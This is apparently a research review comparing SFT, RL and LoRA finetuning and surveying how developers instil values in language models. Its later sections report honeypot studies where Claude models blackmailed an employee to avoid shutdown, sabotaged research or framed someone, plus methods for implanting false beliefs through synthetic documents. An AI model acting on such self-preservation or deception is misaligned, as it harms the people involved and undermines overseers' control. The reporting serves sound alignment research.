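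However, much of SFT's deficit came from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%, yet the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. It probably wrote its answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Without these two tests, the averages are 44.7 for RL, 44.5 for the best mix and 41.7 for training on Qwen3-14B's solutions.

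The team then gave SFT more data. RL had used about 138,000 attempts, of which about 39,600 were correct. Giving SFT as many correct attempts as RL brought it close to RL on the other subjects, and adding about 98,600 wrong attempts closed the remaining gap. The table shows the average over all twelve tests.

| Source of SFT solutions | One per problem | About 138,000 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
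| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The wrong answers helped, possibly because much of their reasoning was sound. Two language models graded samples of them and rated the intermediate steps mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with new correct ones did not improve the result.

SFT on the 90–10 mix scored 0.6 points higher than RL. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference. The team also trained each model only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT on a 50–50 mix scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. It is safer to conclude that SFT matched RL than that SFT did better.

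This recipe still requires RL, because someone has to use it to train the model that writes most of the data. SFT on the same amount of data from Qwen3-14B alone scored only 2.9 points above the base model. The experiment still weakens Chu and colleagues' conclusion that SFT itself is at fault, although Hou and colleagues did not repeat the card game or the navigation task.

The choice of training problems also affects generalisation. SFT generalised better without the problems that the model never solved during RL, even though removing them left only about 10,000 examples. GRPO in effect already ignores these problems. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, also proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap with RL.

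### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that more data helps because it includes more ways of solving problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including symmetry, modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and most were rare. The data covered 101 methods with one solution per problem from the RL-trained model, and 132 with eight attempts per problem.

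These counts overstate the difference in variety. A method counted as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times as large would cover more methods even if the proportions were the same. In a second, more convincing experiment, the team trained one model without the solutions that used rare methods and compared it with a model trained on the usual data. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained without them used rare methods in 40 correct answers, and the other model did so in 108. The training data therefore affected which methods the model used successfully in other subjects, though the team did not report how much this changed its overall score.

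### Which strategies each method strengthens

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of how such preferences carry over to new tasks. In their simplified model, a language model first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out. For a new problem x′ and each training problem xᵢ, a number cᵢ measures how much the model's internal representations of the two overlap. After RL,

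new(z | x′) ∝ base(z | x′) × Π [new(z | xᵢ) / base(z | xᵢ)]^cᵢ

where Π means multiplying over all the training problems. If RL doubles a strategy's probability on one training problem, that problem contributes a factor of 2 to the strategy's weight on a new problem with an overlap of 1, and a factor of 1.41 if the overlap is 0.5.

Suppose algebra and diagrams both solve every training problem, while trial and error solves none. The table shows what the theory predicts for a similar new problem after very long training. RL uses a tiny KL penalty, and the SFT demonstrations use only algebra.

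| Strategy | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| Diagrams | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Trial and error | 10% | 0% | 0% |

RL strengthens both strategies that work on the training problems, algebra and diagrams, and keeps the base model's 2 to 1 ratio between them. SFT strengthens only algebra, the strategy demonstrated. If a new problem needs a diagram, the RL model solves it a third of the time and the SFT model never does. If it needs algebra, the SFT model does better. If it needs trial and error, both models have lost the base model's ability to solve it.

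RL can also lose useful strategies that solve only some of the training problems. In the theory's limit, the model tackles a new problem using only the strategies with the most support from training problems, weighted by how much each training problem overlaps with the new one. The same holds for demonstrated strategies in SFT. The model can still use a rarely demonstrated strategy on a new problem that closely resembles the few it was demonstrated on, which would fit Hou and colleagues' results.

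Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies among up to 16 answers per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may already use these strategies, since 16 samples can easily miss one that it uses rarely.

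They also gave two models the same 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B and trained each model separately with RL on mathematics. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Qwen3-14B: before | SFT | RL | Gemma 3 12B: before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
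| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, SFT improved Qwen's score on four and Gemma's on none. Cheng and colleagues think Qwen benefited from a teacher in its own family, whose strategies were probably closer to its own. This is plausible, but Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, so it had more assistant behaviour to lose. SFT also ran for only one and a half passes over the data, so some of these scores may reflect the early drop that longer training can reverse.

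RL did not transfer reliably either. It improved Qwen on eight of the 14 tests and Gemma on only four, though when it lowered scores, the drops were usually much smaller than SFT's. In one tool-use task, the base Qwen model made the right request once and stopped. After RL, the model also made the right request, but then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong.

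### When data or compute is fixed

For a developer with a fixed set of problems and a program to check answers, collecting several different solutions to each problem is better than training repeatedly on one. Hou and colleagues held training compute roughly constant and found that three passes over the 39,600 correct solutions generalised less well than one pass over all 138,000 attempts. RL collects varied attempts as it runs, while SFT needs someone to generate them first. The comparison did not count the compute used to generate them.

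A developer with a fixed set of long demonstrations should probably train on it several times. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Both runs used the same number of training steps and examples per step. This seems to contradict the previous result, possibly because long solutions from a much stronger model are hard to learn in a single pass, whereas Hou and colleagues' data came largely from a model close to the student. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples scored 63.3%, but took eight times as much training compute.

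SFT is the natural first choice when compute is the main limit and good solutions already exist, particularly if those solutions come from a model related to the student. It raised Qwen's AIME score far more than RL did. If the only available teacher is a poor match for the student, RL is less likely to damage other abilities, provided the student already solves some of the problems. In either case, the developer should test candidate models on subjects outside the training data before choosing one, because success in mathematics was a poor predictor of success in other subjects.

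### Why values may generalise differently

These experiments measure whether a model can solve problems, not what it is inclined to do, and one can improve while the other gets worse. On WildGuardTest, a test of whether a model refuses the right requests, training on mathematics lowered Qwen's accuracy from 74.0% to 66.3% with RL and to 24.5% with SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also found that safety got worse as reasoning improved. The models' reasoning included justifications for answering harmful requests, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much less when the training solutions left out the long reasoning, so the habits that helped in science may also have helped the models produce these justifications.

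Transfer is also easier to test for reasoning habits than for values. Checking a calculation is useful in mathematics, physics and programming, and developers can use the correct answers in each subject to test whether the habit transferred. Examples of a value can fit several interpretations equally well, as the reward for positive sentiment did. More solutions to mathematics problems won't determine which interpretation the model learns, so a developer has to test the value in situations where the interpretations lead to different behaviour.

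## Is it enough to train a small part of the weights?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common form of parameter-efficient finetuning, does about as well as full finetuning in RL and comes close on small SFT datasets. It falls behind when the model has a lot of new material to learn.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

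W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change to W can have, and the constant α sets the scale of the change. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the pretrained model at the start of training.

Full finetuning trains all 16,777,216 weights of this matrix. At rank 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. The added matrices, called an adapter, are so small that one server can hold one copy of the model and many adapters for different purposes.

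Prefix tuning instead places trainable vectors in front of the input to each attention layer (see Zuo, 2024, for an introduction to such methods). A developer can also freeze whole components, such as a model's image encoder, and train the rest.

### What it saves

LoRA mainly saves memory. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the saving for a model with 7 billion weights. Full finetuning with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes 4 bytes for each weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages, or 112 GB in total. With LoRA, each frozen weight takes only 2 bytes, or 14 GB in total. If LoRA adds trainable weights equal to 1% of the model, those take the full 16 bytes each, which adds 1.1 GB. A single 80 GB GPU can hold the resulting 15 GB or so, but not the 112 GB for full finetuning.

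These figures leave out the intermediate results of the computation, which take more memory as batches grow. In the team's measurements, LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with large ones.

The saving in compute is smaller. Full finetuning uses each weight three times per token: to compute the output, to pass the error back to earlier layers, and to calculate the weight's update. LoRA avoids only the third use for the frozen weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) gives 2N² + 6Nr multiplications for an N by N matrix at rank r, compared with 3N² for full finetuning. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA needs 67% of the compute of full finetuning.

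Even this saving may not appear in practice. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA, run with a standard software library, processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full finetuning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), LoRA needed 1.13 to 1.56 times as many training steps to reach the same level, so its total compute was 0.85 to 0.95 times that of full finetuning. These figures come from one run per setting. In RL, the model also has to generate the same number of rollouts whichever weights the developer trains.

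### When LoRA keeps up with full finetuning

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. The training data was either raw documents (up to 20 billion tokens) or questions with answers (about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics), which were repeated up to 16 times. They tested the models on short programming problems and school mathematics. The table gives the best score for each method.

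| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw documents | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, raw documents | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA kept up with full finetuning when trained on questions and answers, but not when trained on raw documents. The ranks most people used were too low for code. After four passes through the questions and answers, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

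Other early comparisons disagreed, partly because of how researchers set LoRA up. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites tests on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model in which LoRA did worse than full finetuning when applied to only two of the attention matrices but matched it when applied to every layer. Thinking Machines Lab found that the number of trained weights does not explain this difference. LoRA at rank 256 on the attention matrices alone did worse than at rank 128 on the MLP matrices, which hold most of a model's weights, although both trained about a quarter of a billion weights.

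Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full finetuning, so a developer who reuses full finetuning's rate will probably underestimate LoRA. With suitable settings, LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets. Very large batches hurt LoRA more than full finetuning, and raising the rank did not help.

The largest recent test comes from Baseten, a company that finetunes models for customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. They measured loss on held-out examples, which is lower when a model predicts those examples better. Full finetuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full finetuning's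 improvement. The gap shrank as models grew, and raising LoRA's rank above 64 brought almost no further gain. Within one model and method, loss tracked the quality of the models' work fairly well, but 98% of the improvement in loss need not mean 98% of the improvement in quality.

LoRA still does worse than full finetuning on larger datasets. In Thinking Machines' distillation study, a rank-32 LoRA trailed full finetuning on AIME 2024 by 13% after SFT on 400,000 prompts, but by only 6% after on-policy distillation.

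### Does LoRA protect older abilities?

LoRA often forgets less than full finetuning, but it doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. After training on the code questions and answers, Biderman and colleagues' fully finetuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of science and common sense, against 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. After training on the mathematics questions, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full finetuning, averaging 56.7% against 55.9% for full finetuning.

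LoRA forgets less than full finetuning partly because it learns less. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA also forgot less when both methods fitted the new task equally well. At large learning rates, LoRA forgot more. This is possible because LoRA limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA and recovered about 4 percentage points by penalizing changes to the weights.

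A developer may get similar protection against forgetting without LoRA. In one experiment in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 percentage point lower on a new tool-use task but 9.3 points higher on older abilities. Researchers who choose each method's learning rate for the new task alone may therefore overstate how well LoRA protects older abilities.

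### Why RL needs so little capacity

In Thinking Machines Lab's RL experiments on mathematics, even a rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as full finetuning. The company attributes this to how little information the reward carries. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and less when the outcome is predictable. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the reward carries 0.47 bits on average.

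The rollout itself adds nothing to this count, because the model generated it. An RL update multiplies the gradient of the rollout's log-probability by the rollout's advantage. The gradient depends only on the model and the rollout, so any information about which answers are right has to come through the advantage.

One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 LoRA for the 8-billion-weight Llama model trains about 3 million weights. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, so this LoRA could store roughly 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as many as the rewards could supply.

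SFT data can contain about one bit per token, so the 20 billion tokens of code in Biderman and colleagues' experiment could hold up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 LoRA on the 8-billion-weight Llama trains 0.7 billion weights, which can store about 1.4 billion bits, so it is unsurprising that a similar LoRA fell behind. But a model would need one bit per token only to memorise the text exactly. Learning what is useful in it may take far fewer bits, and nobody can yet predict exactly when a given LoRA will reach its capacity.

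The argument also doesn't directly cover on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores every token. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) suggests another reason for the smaller gap there. It measured the stable rank of the weight changes, roughly the number of directions that account for most of a change. The median stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 during on-policy distillation but rose from 14.9 to 27.6 during SFT. A low-rank update can more easily represent a change concentrated in fewer directions. But the SFT run was much longer and used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

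### Does RL change only a few weights?

RL seems to change only a minority of the weights, even when every weight is trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged after RL or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT.

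They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better. One scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% for the original. This does not yet save compute, because a developer needs the first full run to find out which weights to train.

These sparse changes are also quite different from LoRA's. Changing only the 4,096 numbers on the diagonal of the matrix above affects 0.02% of its weights, but the change can have the full rank of 4,096. A rank-1 LoRA can change all 16.8 million weights, but every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the RL changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. So RL doesn't find low-rank solutions by itself, although LoRA's results show that good ones exist.

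Mukherjee and colleagues thought that the changes were sparse mainly because RL trains on text close to what the model already writes. Later work points to the learning rate and rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% are unchanged afterwards in the 16-bit format that models usually compute in. This format cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, that weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed.

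Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted unchanged weights with a test designed for 16-bit rounding and still found far more after RL (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%). This difference is compatible with the rounding explanation, because RL usually needs lower learning rates than SFT to stay stable.

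In distillation, the learning rate also had a larger effect than whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Piskorz and colleagues found 85% to 90% of weights unchanged at their lower rate and 52% to 60% at the higher one, across both sources of text. Sparse weight changes are therefore weak evidence that RL preserves a model in a special way.

### Distorted features in image models

An image classifier turns a picture into features, which are numbers that describe its content, and its final layer turns these into a label. For a new task, the developer often replaces the final layer with an untrained one. If the developer then trains the whole network from the start, the new layer's errors also change the features. The features change more for pictures like the training examples than for other kinds, so the final layer may learn to use features that no longer match those of sketches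 or foggy scenes, for example.

One remedy, called LP-FT, trains the final layer first and then the whole network at a low learning rate. The final layer already works reasonably well by the time the features start to change, so its errors disturb them less.

Another option is to limit how far the weights can move. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that takes an ordinary training step, then pulls the weights back towards their original values if they have moved beyond a limit. If the limit is 1 and a row of weights has moved by 4, the method keeps the direction of the move but shrinks it to a quarter. It learns a separate limit for each layer by checking whether a larger or smaller move would fit the next batch of training images better. On tasks such as classifying images and labelling their parts, models trained this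 way were more accurate on unfamiliar styles and corrupted images than models finetuned in the ordinary way. The method was also about 35% faster than earlier methods of this kind.

LoRA can work for image models too. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) adapted a model to sonar images and, over three repeats, found no clear difference between training 0.26% of the weights and full finetuning. The results varied so much between repeats that the paper could have missed a modest difference.

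### Correcting the 2023 rule

LoRA saves mostly memory, and on a large dataset it can need more compute than full finetuning. The choice between full and parameter-efficient finetuning therefore shouldn't depend on compute alone, as it does in the Gradient essay. In Biderman and colleagues' experiment with raw code, LoRA took 20 billion tokens to reach about the score that full finetuning reached with 4 billion. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 256 needs about 79% as much compute per token as full finetuning, so it used roughly four times as much compute to reach that score.

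How much the model has to learn is a good guide to whether training a small part of the weights is enough. For RL with right-or-wrong rewards, a low-rank LoRA is a sensible default, even for a developer with compute to spare. For a few thousand demonstrations, O'Neill and colleagues' results support a rank of 32 or 64 on every layer, with a learning rate chosen for LoRA. For billions of tokens of new documents, full finetuning is usually worth the extra memory.

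## How are values and character instilled, as opposed to skills?

Examples of good behaviour can be consistent with several values, so developers have begun to also train models on the reasons for that behaviour and on documents that describe the character they want. In the developers' own tests, adding these often works better than using examples alone, but outside researchers have found that a little conflicting data later in training can cancel the effect.

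### Tests that tempt the model

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from many AI companies sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could threaten to expose the affair. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

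*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause of this failure in its Claude models and changed their training. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

The team considered whether Anthropic's own training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model acted by itself using tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model seems to have read the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. It then fell back on its pretraining prior to continue the story, and its pretraining data includes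 a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

Some of the evidence for this is good. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character alone. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them about blackmail or similar temptations, also reduced misconduct. The other argument is that misconduct kept falling during RL, so RL was probably not the source. But that RL used only harmlessness tasks, so the result is weak evidence on whether training for skills such as coding had contributed.

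### Reasons as well as actions

Training the model on situations like the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. The team sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI resisted the temptation, and used them for SFT.

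The team then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses, and removed them before training. The best version told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model again resisted the temptation in every example, but it now discussed why giving in would be wrong. In earlier responses, it had often just carried on with the task. Training on the new responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

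In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to cut more than 10% of capacity without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approvals while keeping people in charge.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
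|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists and gives ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user in a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Three million tokens of advice therefore worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling them. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of bad behaviour. That assessment matters more than the honeypots, because training on scenarios like the test can stop the tested behaviour without removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

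Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. An AI that doesn't sabotage a rival when it has the chance might be principled, or it might not have noticed the chance. If it explains why sabotage would be wrong, it is much less likely to have missed the chance.

Part of the result may also have a more mundane explanation. If the model already resisted about 78% of such temptations, the decision to resist adds only −ln 0.78, or 0.25, to the loss on a transcript of about 3,000 tokens. The rest of the transcript resembles what the model would have written anyway, so training on it changes little. Responses written under extra instructions differ more from the model's defaults, so training on them changes the model more, whatever they contain. The experiments don't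 fully separate this effect from the effect of giving reasons.

### How Anthropic made the advice data

The team built the advice dataset in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, into short sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
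3. Have Claude draft the user's message and the system prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the draft, for instance by removing the long, tidy explanations that real users seldom write.
5. Generate a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have a new instance of Claude read the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

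Leaving out step 4 raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewrite, raised it to 19%, hardly better than no training at all. Advice about dilemmas is therefore not enough by itself. The constitution works here through the wording of the answers, whereas in Constitutional AI written principles also guided the choice between pairs of answers.

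### Training on documents

The same team also taught the constitution through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In SDF, a language model writes many documents that would exist if some claim were true, and the developer trains the target model on them with the pretraining objective. The documents have no user or assistant, so they can discuss a principle at length, report what other people think of it, or show a character's private thoughts, which is awkward in a chat.

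To keep the documents varied, Claude first listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It split each type into subtypes, including a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI, and wrote several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude then revised every document, and a final step scored them and discarded the weaker ones. The instructions were to include some critical and neutral documents and not to invent facts about the outside world, since the model would learn those too.

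Anthropic mixed these documents with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described how an AI kept calm, set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations. With a large dataset of both kinds, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect. Results were still improving at 350 million tokens, over a hundred times the size of the advice dataset.

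To compare documents with chat, the team turned each document into a user's question and an answer containing the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was small on open-ended questions about values. The suggested explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents in pretraining, while chat mostly teaches it how to use them. Chats that state facts the model has never seen may also teach it to make things up, as in Schulman's example.

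A model might also learn to recite a constitution without following it. Across the team's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than the text. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Apparently they had learned some things about a character called Claude that they did not fully apply to themselves. This gap remained after the team added good chat examples, and Claude Opus 4.5 has it too.

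The team then used RL to train four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first been trained on constitutional documents. All four improved, and the versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead. In a separate RL experiment, adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat prompts and using more varied system prompts made behaviour on the honeypots improve somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This supports the idea that the original failure came from a narrow range of training situations.

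### How firmly implanted beliefs hold

Anthropic's use of documents builds on research into implanting false facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model treats an implanted claim as knowledge or only repeats it. They trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 24 claims, one at a time. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true and generated 40,000 documents set in that world. They marked each document with a short tag and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages, because without these steps the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

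One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The team tested it in three ways:

- Generality: does the model use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, or allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget?
- Robustness: does it keep the belief when told that it was finetuned on something false, or when a second model argues against it for four turns?
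- Internal representation: do the model's internal activations for the claim look like those for true statements?

A system prompt written to be as convincing as possible did well on the first test, but the model often dropped the belief when challenged. A method that edits the weights associated with a single fact did badly on all three tests. SDF usually passed all three, and models did not drop the belief when allowed to reason for longer. Varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description.

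SDF was less reliable when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. In a stricter version of the third test, a classifier trained on the activations could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, failing only on the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events.

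A statement about how Claude behaves should be fairly easy to implant by this standard, since little in the pretraining data contradicts it, but believing the statement is different from acting on it. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and leave open whether their results apply to values. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It used a similar method, with about 200 million tokens of documents, to teach a Llama model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks helps developers and is compatible with good behaviour. This did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broader misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to exploit such flaws.

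### The trial on Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted these methods to Gemini 3 Flash and published its results in June 2026. The team started from a short list of desired traits and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate documents about a world in which Gemini has those traits, as well as single-turn chats in which it displays them.

The team chose four safety tests that differed from this data:

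- Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to have delusions confirmed.
- Gemini works under strong pressure to meet a target and can do so by breaking a rule.
- Gemini handles email and faces a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy, as in Anthropic's honeypots.
- An auditing model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, and changes its approach as it goes.

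Chat data improved the results on all four tests, mildly to significantly. Documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of chat data. General chat and coding ability stayed about the same. Chat data therefore improved behaviour more than documents did, but documents were better for teaching the model to list its values, much as in Anthropic's comparison. The early document-trained models could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

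Document training was also much harder. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's abilities. The team had more success training on documents before the model learned to chat, because there were no chat skills yet to erase. The best list of traits also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team did not test these choices one at a time, so they are informed guesses.

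The team also tried preference training, pairing each good response with one written without the trait in the system prompt. Ordinary DPO mainly made the rejected responses less likely instead of making the good ones more likely, because its loss allows either. A bounded version was sometimes slightly better than SFT but harder to keep stable, and the team decided it was not worth using.

Reasonable examples can add up to a bad dataset. In an early attempt to teach good judgement about when to act, the team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of an unclear request. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Every example had an unclear request, so a model that always asked fitted the data as well as one that asked only when necessary. Mixing in ordinary chat data reduced problems of this kind. It also prevented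 the model from losing some of its ability to use tools, which had happened because the new examples contained no tool use. On a safety test, this loss can look like a refusal to do something harmful.

Google DeepMind now looks for such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features. A second step merges the lists, and a third counts how often each feature occurs in the dataset. Some patterns affect how the model responds without changing its test scores. Removing examples that opened by validating the user's feelings cut such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's responses, but the model became no better or worse at resisting delusions.

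### Adding values during pretraining

If misconduct comes from the pretraining prior, a developer could try to change pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with two options. One option, such as avoiding shutdown, was harmful but useful to an AI with almost any goal.

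For each of 2,671 of these scenarios, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The documents came in two versions, one where the AI chose well and one where it chose badly, and they explained why. They made up about 1% of the training data. The other 1,503 scenarios were based on a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, textbook scenarios |
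|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO and received a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model pretrained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

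A developer may not have to repeat pretraining to get this benefit. A model given 500 million tokens of good documents in a short extra stage at the end made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as many throughout training. The documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These tests are much easier than Anthropic's. Choosing between two written options shows what a model expects an AI to do, and a small model cannot carry out a long plan with tools. The textbook scenarios had no training documents written for them, but they covered the same kinds of risk in the same format as the scenarios that did. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs also made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text, which is hard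 to explain if models simply copy the AIs they read about.

### What later training can undo

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same kind of documents on a larger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, one on a similar amount about badly behaved AIs, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

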